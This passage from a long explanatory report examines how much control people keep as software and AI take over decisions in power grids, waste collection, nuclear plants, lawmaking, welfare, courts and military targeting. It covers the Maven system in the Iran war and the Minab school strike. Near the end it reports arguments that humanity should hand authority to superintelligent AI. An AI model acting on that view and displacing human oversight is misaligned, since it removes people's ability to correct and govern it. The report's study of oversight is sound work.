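| Emergencies | Automatic switches, then people | Which customers lose power, and how to restore it |

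Suppose customers need 100 megawatts for an hour. A wind farm can supply 40 at almost no cost, a modern gas plant can supply 50 at $30 per megawatt-hour, and an older gas plant can supply 50 at $60. The cheapest choice is to use everything from the first two and 10 megawatts from the older plant, which costs $2,100. If the line from the wind farm can carry only 25 megawatts, the older plant must supply 25, and the cost rises to $3,000. Dispatch software solves this problem for hundreds of plants and thousands of lines.

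No operator could make this decision by hand in five minutes, so people delegated it to software long ago. Regulators and grid companies still set the software's goal, which is to minimise cost, and decide how much spare capacity it must hold back and what counts as a safe load on a line. Engineers can also check its answer against those instructions, which is much harder with a learning system that develops its own rules.

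Power grid control rooms are starting to use AI for paperwork. In 2025 California's grid operator planned a pilot of Genie, a program that reads reports of planned outages and picks out what matters for operators. This would save operators some reading, but it could also determine which outages they notice.

Many generating sites run with nobody present. Operators in regional centres start and stop the turbines at most Norwegian hydropower stations, and NextEra watches wind and solar farms across the United States from a control centre in Florida. Crews visit to make repairs.

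Grid emergencies demand both speed and judgement. On 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain and Portugal disconnected one after another, and both countries lost power within seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to prevent it. People then spent hours restarting plants and reconnecting the grid piece by piece. Operators in Texas had more time in February 2021, when extreme cold knocked out power stations. They ordered utilities to cut off millions of customers to save the rest of the grid, which came within about five minutes of a possible total collapse. More than two hundred people died in the storm and its aftermath. A machine could carry out such cuts faster, but deciding who should lose heating first requires judgement about people's lives as well as engineering.

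### How many jobs are left

Official US projections show little change in the number of waste collectors and a modest fall in the number of power operators. The power figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, cover 2025 to 2035. The collector figures, which *Refuse and Recyclable Material Collectors* repeats from an earlier round of projections, cover 2024 to 2034.

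| American occupation | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and recyclable material collectors | 147,900 | 149,200 | +0.9% |
| Power plant operators, except nuclear | 29,800 | 28,300 | −5% |
| Power distributors and dispatchers | 8,600 | 8,700 | +1% |
| Nuclear reactor operators | 5,200 | 4,900 | −6% |

Past projections have a mixed record. Waste Dive, a trade publication, reported that the bureau expected 17,700 more collectors between 2016 and 2026, a rise of 13%. That implies about 136,000 collectors in 2016, so the number had grown by about 9% by 2024, roughly as forecast. The forecast for power was much less accurate. *Job Outlook for Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* lists 54,700 of these workers in 2016 and gives the bureau's projection that only 1% of the jobs would disappear in a decade. Truity's *Power Plant Operators, Distributors,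 and Dispatchers* lists 43,700 in 2021, a fall of 20% in five years.

The total was 43,700 again in 2025, so the fall came before the recent advances in AI. Coal plant closures probably explain some of it. The bureau has also revised its forecast quickly. Its projections for 2024 to 2034, in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, showed the number of non-nuclear plant operators falling by 11%, more than twice the decline it now expects. None of these figures is strong evidence about what AI will do by 2035.

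Repair work is growing faster than control-room work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment of wind turbine service technicians expected to increase 49.9 percent* (2025) projects that the number of wind technicians will grow by about half by 2034. Climbing a turbine to replace a part is hard to automate, but doing that work doesn't give technicians any control over when the turbine runs.

### Hands and decisions

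If software sets a bin lorry's route and the time allowed for each street, the crew decides little beyond how to handle exceptions. Similarly, if a private haulier's AI system sets each customer's charge and a manager approves the list, the haulier has delegated a decision that customers care about, even though every truck has a driver.

A waste collection service with driverless trucks could still be human-run. Councillors might decide how often to collect, whether to charge for garden waste and where to build an incinerator, then leave the driving to machines. They would need staff who could question the software's plan, because a recommendation to move from weekly to fortnightly collection may look like a technical result even though it depends on a judgement that lower taxes are worth smellier bins.

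In 2017, Boston's schools used an algorithm from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan bus routes, which removed about 50 buses and saved some $5 million a year. They also used an algorithm to choose new school starting times. Many parents protested when they learned that their children would start much earlier or later, and forced the schools to drop the new times. The schools kept the bus routes. Parents seemed to accept an algorithm planning the routes as long as it didn't disrupt their working day.

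### Would customers notice?

Nobody seems to have measured how much extra people would pay to have humans collect their bins or generate their electricity. The amount would probably be small, since people tend to welcome capable machines for impersonal tasks like these. American suburbs have been replacing collection crews with side-loading trucks for half a century, without any notable campaign to bring the crews back.

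Households could care whether people run their power stations, even though they can't tell from the electricity itself. Some customers pay extra for "green" electricity, although the current reaching their homes is the same as their neighbours', and rely on certificates to show that a renewable plant produced a matching amount. A supplier could in principle sell human-run electricity in the same way, but the obstacle is demand. People buy green electricity because they worry about the climate, and they would need a comparably strong reason to worry about power stations run without people.

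People may care more about who owns and directs these services than about whether humans do the work. British polls regularly find majorities in favour of public ownership of energy companies. That preference concerns who makes decisions and gets the profits, and someone can hold it and be happy for machines to operate the equipment.

Waste collection involves a little more human contact than power generation. Children wave at the truck, and a crew may notice that an elderly resident's bin has not appeared for two weeks. Residents who value this contact could afford to keep it. Collectors in the waste industry earn about $53,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If a truck serves 5,000 households a week, two extra crew members cost each household about $21 a year in wages. Many cities have dropped the extra crew members anyway, which suggests that residents either don't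 think they are worth $21 a year or were never asked.

### Difficulty, cost and the price of a mistake

Waste collection is still done by people more because it is hard to automate than because anyone prefers it that way. A bin lorry works among parked cars, cyclists and children, and handles objects not designed for machines. A company can mechanise lifting by giving everyone the same bin, but it can't standardise what happens in the street. Removing the last worker also saves less than removing the others. In the example of the 5,000 households, the driver's wages cost each household only about $11 a year, and a driverless truck would still need remote supervisors and someone to handle exceptions.

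Safety gives employers a reason to automate. Waste and recycling collectors had the fifth deadliest job in the United States in 2024, according to official data reported by Waste Dive. Their rate of 37.4 deaths per 100,000 workers was more than ten times the rate for all American workers. Most of the deaths in solid waste collection involved transport. Automating the work done behind the truck removes the risk that a helper there will fall off it or be hit by a passing car.

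In power generation, workers cost little compared with the equipment they run. Paying all 43,700 American operators and dispatchers the median wage of $105,080 would cost about $4.6 billion a year, which is roughly $35 per household and about 1% of what Americans spend on electricity. A company that dismissed all of its operators and dispatchers could barely lower its prices, so competition puts less pressure on these jobs than on most.

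The earlier formula for deciding when to check a machine's work explains much of the difference between the two services. Suppose a check costs $20 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. If a missed bin costs $30 to put right, a check saves at most $18, so checking each bin never pays. If a reactor accident would cost $10 billion, checking a decision pays even when the chance of a catastrophic error is only one in 300 million. Real accidents rarely come from a single decision, and real reviewers often catch fewer errors than this, but the difference in stakes is so large that the conclusion would hold under much worse assumptions.

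Liability works similarly. A company must pay for damage whether a person or a machine caused it, so it has a reason to keep people wherever they prevent expensive accidents. Once machines have the better safety record, liability gives the company a reason to remove those people.

Unions can slow the process or get workers paid for accepting it. New York's sanitation trucks had crews of three until the early 1980s, when the city reduced them to two and agreed to give the remaining union members part of the savings as a bonus for the extra productivity.

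### Why reactors have licensed operators

Nuclear power offers the clearest example of a law that keeps people in charge. An American reactor operator must pass medical and licensing examinations, then take further tests every year to keep the licence. Existing licences are valid only for a particular plant.

The rules on staffing grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling water. Before the accident, a nuclear plant needed an operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. Afterward, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants to keep a senior operator in the control room except when the reactor was shut down and cool. A 1983 rule set minimum numbers of licensed staff for every shift, according to the commission's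 *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). Human error had made the accident worse, and the commission responded by requiring more people, with better training.

The commission's *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades* (2026) announced a more flexible set of rules, Part 53, on 25 March. A company can propose its own staffing and, if the regulator agrees, run reactors at several sites from one control room. The law firm Pillsbury compares one of the new licences to an airline pilot's because it covers every reactor of the same design.

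Part 53 treats some reactors differently because their design keeps the public safe in an accident without any human action. Even so, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires enough licensed operators to monitor such reactors continually, with somebody responsible at all times. The operators may be hundreds of miles away, but they must be able to start a shutdown immediately, which gives them real authority over the most important decision.

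Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, but they need not make every adjustment. The reactor may change its output automatically as demand for electricity changes, but either an operator or an automatic system must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant.

Small reactors create financial pressure to go further. The regulator's staff normally expect a large plant to have enough licensed people for five rotating shifts, so filling one post around the clock takes about five people. At the median reactor operator's wage of $122,890, those five cost about $614,000 a year. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, this adds 8 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant and nearly $16 at a 5-megawatt microreactor, which could decide whether anyone buys the microreactor.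 Twenty such microreactors with one post each would need 100 operators, or five if one person at a time could watch all twenty.

On 1 May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, a proposal known as Part 57. According to the commission's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include designs and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Targeted inspections would replace full-time on-site inspectors. A single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine.

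The proposal covers only reactors with limited potential for harm. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* gives the two main conditions. The reactor may contain no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material, and the worst accident analyzed must expose a person in the public area outside it to no more than 1 rem of radiation, about the dose from an abdominal CT scan. In terms of the formula, the regulator would relax the human check because the design already reduces the loss from a mistake.

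The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, supports the general direction of the proposal but finds gaps in it. Remote and autonomous operation removes some opportunities for human error but changes how people detect, diagnose and correct problems. The institute wants the regulator to explain what would replace resident inspectors, and how a company would keep showing over a reactor's life that safety doesn't depend on its operators. The rule was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major reactor rule completed under the president's order to speed up licensing.

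The law has kept people in control rooms because accidents are dangerous, and regulators are loosening that requirement for reactors they consider less dangerous. Neither set of rules offers much support to a voter who wants human operators for their own sake.

### What strikes have won

Strikes give a rough idea of what workers' leverage has been worth.

On 1 February 1968 a faulty compactor in Memphis, Tennessee, crushed Echol Cole and Robert Walker, two sanitation workers sheltering from the rain in the back of their truck. Eleven days later about 1,300 of the city's Black sanitation workers went on strike for safer conditions, better pay and recognition of their union. Rubbish piled up, but Mayor Henry Loeb refused to give in and used supervisors and replacement workers to run a reduced service. The strikers and their supporters marched and boycotted shops in the city centre. On 4 April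 an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr., who had come to Memphis to support the strike. President Lyndon Johnson then sent a senior official to help reach a settlement. The strike ended on 16 April, when the city agreed to recognise the union and raise pay by 15 cents an hour in two steps.

The city needed its rubbish collectors, but Loeb held out for weeks because he could get part of their work done without them. The two sides reached an agreement only after a national crisis added to the pressure from the uncollected rubbish.

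Birmingham in England has managed without many of its collectors for far longer. The dispute began in January 2025 and became an all-out strike that March, after the council decided to remove a role from its collection crews. The union, Unite, said the role was essential for safety. The Workers Revolutionary Party, which supports the strikers, says in *Birmingham bin strikers fighting Unite betrayal!* (2026) that they were resisting a pay cut of £8,000. The council has disputed how many workers would lose that much. By the end of March 2025, about 17,000 tonnes of rubbish lay in the streets, and the council declared a major incident.

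The council then used agency crews to restore much of the ordinary rubbish collection, but some neighbourhoods went almost two years without recycling collections. In June 2026, Unite said the two sides had agreed a deal in March, but the council said there was no deal, according to *Union disputes council's 'no deal' claim on Birmingham bin strike*. A new coalition took over the council that summer and reached a framework agreement with the union. On 26 November, almost 700 days after the dispute began, the external auditor was still checking whether the agreement was lawful and affordable, according to Black Country Radio's *Why residents are still waiting for bins strike deal*.

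An earlier strike helps explain the caution. Birmingham ended a bin strike in 2017 by agreeing to the role that it later tried to remove, and the council came to fear that the role would expose it to equal-pay claims from women in other jobs. The council's leader, Roger Harmer, said the 2017 settlement had caused "really severe further problems". The collectors had leverage in 2017, but the role they won with it helped to cause the next dispute.

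A long strike can be a weak one. Birmingham's has lasted more than ten times as long as the one in Memphis largely because the council could restore the service residents most needed. Power workers have occasionally had much greater leverage. In May 1974, unionists in Northern Ireland called a general strike to oppose a new government shared with Irish nationalists. Many people ignored it at first, and paramilitaries intimidated others into staying at home. But workers at the power stations cut the electricity supply, which closed factories, and the British army lacked the skills to run the stations without them. The government collapsed in two weeks.

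That strike brought down a government that voters had helped to choose, so leverage in the hands of a few essential workers does not always serve the public. The strike depended on the workers having skills that soldiers lacked, whereas the army could have replaced striking bin lorry drivers.

With side loaders, fewer workers are able to stop a collection, but a council also has fewer to replace if they strike. Driverless trucks would leave no drivers to strike. Remote operation could likewise let a few operators run a whole fleet of power plants, and their absence would matter only if the plants couldn't run without them. Even at a reactor designed to run safely on its own, operators would have some leverage because Part 53 requires licensed people to monitor it. If they all walked out and the company could find no others, it would have to shut the reactor down.

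Companies plan for work stoppages. In June 2012 Entergy, the owner of the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, locked out about 240 union workers during a contract dispute and kept the reactor running with managers and replacement staff.

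## Government: which decisions stay with people

American nuclear reactors have licensed operators because the law requires them, and a government can change that law. If people lost control of government, they would also lose their main way of keeping other institutions human-run. Officials already use AI to draft laws, advise ministers, sort benefit claims, write court rulings and choose targets in war. People still have formal authority over all of these tasks, but how much they actually decide varies widely.

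### Drafting and advice

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had given it a 49-word prompt asking for a law to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He told his colleagues only after the law had passed. ChatGPT added two ideas he hadn't thought of: a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter, and free water for the household if the city missed it. The councillors could have removed either one, but the deadline became law because it was in the draft, even though nobody had asked for it.

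The United Arab Emirates wants AI to help write laws for the whole country. It announced the plan in April 2025, and the system was still in development in November 2026, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report on a speech by the cabinet's secretary general, Maryam Al Hammadi. The government aims to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70% and open the system next year to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. The system would connect laws with court judgments, public services and public opinion, look for gaps, propose drafts for specialists to review, and track each law's effects once it is in force. Because the system would look for the gaps, it would have a large influence on which laws people consider, even if specialists read every draft carefully.

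Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that a new federal decree-law lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions but does not let AI exercise their discretionary powers. Where an official has to use judgement, AI may only analyse and recommend. People must be told if AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision that has legal consequences for them. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence, and said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a mistake. She said the government wants to shift half its work towards AI agents within two years.

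Residents of the Emirates already have little say in legislation, because the hereditary rulers and their cabinet make federal law and the partly elected national council only advises them. Using AI to draft laws faster would take little influence from the public, but it could still shift some from the rulers and their lawyers to the AI system.

AI advice is harder to observe than AI drafting. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. They hadn't voted for his human advisers either, and he could compare a chatbot's answer with theirs. But while outsiders can examine the text of a draft law, they can't tell whether a private conversation with a chatbot changed a prime minister's mind.

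### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had been helping people use the government's website, and Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

More than a year later, the government has not yet built the system in which Diella would do this work. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the new procurement model, says decision-making "will remain human". Diella is supposed to collect information on each bidder from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to gather documents. It would also supervise how officials write technical specifications, set the maximum price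 and evaluate bids. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* says the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, she promises it within the autumn, a year earlier.

For now, Diella has a title but little power. The planned role could give it considerable authority even if a person signs every contract. For example, if a road tender requires bidders to have completed five similar roads, and only one local company has done so, whoever wrote that requirement has effectively chosen the winner before anyone opens a bid.

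Software can't free tenders from corruption if corrupt people control the software. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the agency that created Diella was under investigation for rigged tenders. Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation doesn't prove guilt or show that anyone used Diella to rig a contract, but it is a reason to ask who sets the system's instructions, which matters more here than whether the minister is human.

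### Benefits and courts

Governments used algorithms in welfare offices long before today's AI, and some were far simpler. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on facts such as their age and disability and their answers in an interview. The group determined what help they could get, and people in the third group could get very little. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Researchers found that clerks lacked time, feared having to justify a change to their managers, or believed the formula was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to the way the government had set the rules.

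Amsterdam spent years developing a model to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look, and consulted welfare recipients and outside experts about bias. In a 2023 pilot, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding them and was biased against some groups, so the city dropped it. The city could do this easily because it still had caseworkers and had compared the model with them.

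Judges have mostly encountered AI as a drafting tool. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. The judges later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used a similar program called Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Both judges had formal authority over their rulings but had evidently not read them closely enough.

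The lawyers caught the errors because their clients stood to lose. The earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile is based on an employer's costs, but lawyers the court doesn't employ check its work, and they have a strong reason to read every line. A benefit claimant, by contrast, rarely has a lawyer and may see only the result.

### What citizens accept

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Seven in ten thought AI should play at least a small part in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and about six in ten thought the same about identifying criminal suspects. Most wanted AI to play no part in deciding how to govern the country.

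In a 2020 experiment, Theo Araujo and colleagues gave 958 Dutch adults examples of decisions in health, justice and the media, made by either AI or a human expert. Participants often rated the AI's decisions as highly as the expert's, or higher. The experts were professionals rather than elected officials.

Elected government is different, because people also care whether they had a say. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany about three ways of setting the European Union's budget: politicians decide alone, AI decides alone, or AI proposes a budget that politicians must approve. Participants considered the first the most democratic and tended to see the second as illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement about as well as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the result.

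Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in 2022 that Americans considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave reasons that people could follow. It also had more to do with whether participants expected an accurate and thorough decision than with whether they thought the judge would understand the person in court. If that is right, a more accurate and thorough AI judge could weaken the objection. But some of the Americans who told Friis and Riley that automating administrative judges was repugnant may have had an objection that better performance wouldn't change.

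In surveys, AI gets the most support when the alternative is politicians. In 2021, Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm. Across the European countries surveyed, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were opposed. In the university's 2019 survey, only about a quarter of Europeans said AI should make important decisions about running their country.

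The wording probably explains much of the difference between 51% and a quarter, because the 2021 question let people reject politicians they disliked. The results still count against the view that people will insist on human-run government. People may value democracy but think so little of their representatives that a machine seems no worse. Nobody surveyed had lived under an AI legislature, so although the answers show that support for human rule is weaker than one might hope, they don't show that voters would give it up.

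People may also be satisfied with very little human involvement. In a Japanese experiment on AI-written care plans for elderly people, Naomi Aoki found that participants trusted the AI more when told that humans would stay involved in the decision, even though they were given no evidence that the humans would catch its mistakes. The Polish job centres could truthfully have given the same assurance, because humans were involved in their decisions too.

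### The right to a human decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

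Governments mostly rely on the third exception. German tax offices, for example, may issue fully automatic tax assessments. For administrative decisions in general, Germany allows full automation only if a law permits it and the official would have no discretion. This is close to the new Emirati rule. Both depend on officials being able to tell when applying a rule requires judgement. That is fairly easy for a tax allowance, but much harder for deciding whether somebody is "actively seeking work".

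The word "solely" is the weak point, since an employer or agency could add a person who approves everything. Regulators say the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and courts have sometimes enforced this. In April 2023, a court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if lenders rely heavily on that score when deciding whom to refuse.

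Some of this protection is getting weaker. Britain, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help to decide on public benefits, asylum claims and court cases. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

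The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. During 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Europeans have had the right in Article 22 for more than eight years, but the rule requiring developers to build systems that a human can properly oversee does not yet apply.

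### Does a human change the outcome?

In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that requiring oversight can make things worse, because it gives agencies an excuse to use a flawed system and someone to blame when it fails.

A later experiment by the European Commission's research centre supports his concern. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, some from a fair system and some from a discriminatory one. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

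Child welfare workers who answer calls about possible neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a computer's risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. In a 2022 study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if workers had simply followed the algorithm, compared with 9 points under the decisions they actually made.

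The Allegheny workers had information that wasn't in the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. Polish clerks had little beyond the score, and they had a queue to get through. A reviewer's access to other information is probably a better sign that oversight will work than a law requiring oversight.

Human involvement can also change which values a decision reflects. Virginia gave its judges a risk score to use in sentencing, and young offenders got higher scores because they reoffend more often. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often showed young people leniency anyway, and that the scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. Many people think a nineteen-year-old deserves another chance, though someone who wanted only accurate predictions would call this outcome a failure. The judges could give young people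 that chance only because they had the authority to ignore the score.

### Maven in the Iran war

The AI Act excludes military systems, where the pressure to decide faster than rivals is strongest. United States policy requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It can list and rank possible targets, and suggest which unit should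 attack and with what weapon. After a strike, it can review the damage and produce a new list within minutes. Maven had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. The US military later barred Anthropic as a supplier, in a dispute over the company's refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds or less. Over the first 38 days, American forces alone struck more than 13,000 targets, or about one every four minutes. But these rates don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people review targets at the same time and prepare some of them years in advance.

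The number of reviewers matters much more. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven had matched, with about 20 people, the output of a targeting team of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If each person worked 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, 2,000 people could give each target 24 hours of work, while 20 people could give each about 14 minutes. These aren't the staffing levels for the Iran war, but they show how a faster system can reduce human review without anyone deciding to remove it, even though a person could still approve every target.

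Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check whether targets were legitimate. He also thought the military had mistaken the pace of its strikes for progress towards winning. By July, the commander of American forces in the region had reportedly warned Washington that the target list was mostly used up, yet Iran was still fighting in November. People chose to start the war and set its aims, but a system built to supply targets may encourage them to judge progress by counting targets, much as Christiano feared institutions would pursue whatever they could measure.

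### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Klare reports over 170 deaths. The building had once been part of a military base. The Pentagon hadn't published the findings of its investigation by late November, so what is known about the cause comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

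Early reports blamed people for the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error. It added that Claude does not directly create targets. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explained how such an error could happen, based on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades. Analysts had apparently missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

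Later reports complicated this account. In July, three sources told CNN that the military's targeting software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the computer systems weren't connected.

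Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg in September about a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei, whose company makes Claude, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

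Klare calls AI's role unclear, but he also writes that the school was put on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. That conflicts with Albergotti's account, in which people had put the school on an older list. The two accounts could be partly reconciled if software took the old entry from the human list and gave it priority in a new one, but the public evidence doesn't establish that this happened.

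The other accounts are easier to reconcile. An error can begin with a human analyst and survive because later reviewers assume the system would have caught it. If the CNN report is right, the software flagged the old intelligence, but people under pressure to move quickly ignored the warning. Minab therefore suggests that human approval may not be a real check, even with military lawyers and a review in the days before the strike. It is poor evidence that a machine chose to bomb a school.

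Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up these errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He says militaries don't get AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

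The American command for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The added AI checks may well save lives if AI is as good at spotting a school as Albergotti suggests. But the military has responded to a failure of human review partly by giving AI more of the reviewing, as Anthropic did with its programming agent. The military also shows no sign of giving up Maven. The Pentagon made it a formal long-term programme in March, which helps secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

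### Promises of human control

In November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had publicly agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

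The nuclear commitment concerns a rare decision that a president can consider personally. A promise to involve humans in all military decisions covers thousands of strikes, and it means little unless it specifies how much time and information those humans must have. By most accounts, people reviewed the targets in Iran, so the attack on the Minab school could have happened under the promise that Bessent described.

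The same month, AI companies argued over whether people should keep control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once this is safe. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. As she describes the argument, refusing to hand over a decision becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can. Its supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think people should use once evidence shows the cars are safer.

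Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

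Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He opposes letting AI govern but is more open to letting it complete tasks by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer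 drug, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's earlier remarks and his reply are compatible if turning over a life-critical decision means letting AI drive an ambulance, but much less so if it means letting AI decide who gets one. Governments make many decisions of the second kind, such as assessing benefit claims, sentencing offenders and approving military targets. Each can look like a single task, but a state that handed all of them to AI would have handed over much of governing. Democratic approval is a safeguard only if the people voting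 know what they are approving, and Porto Alegre's councillors did not know that AI had written the law they passed.

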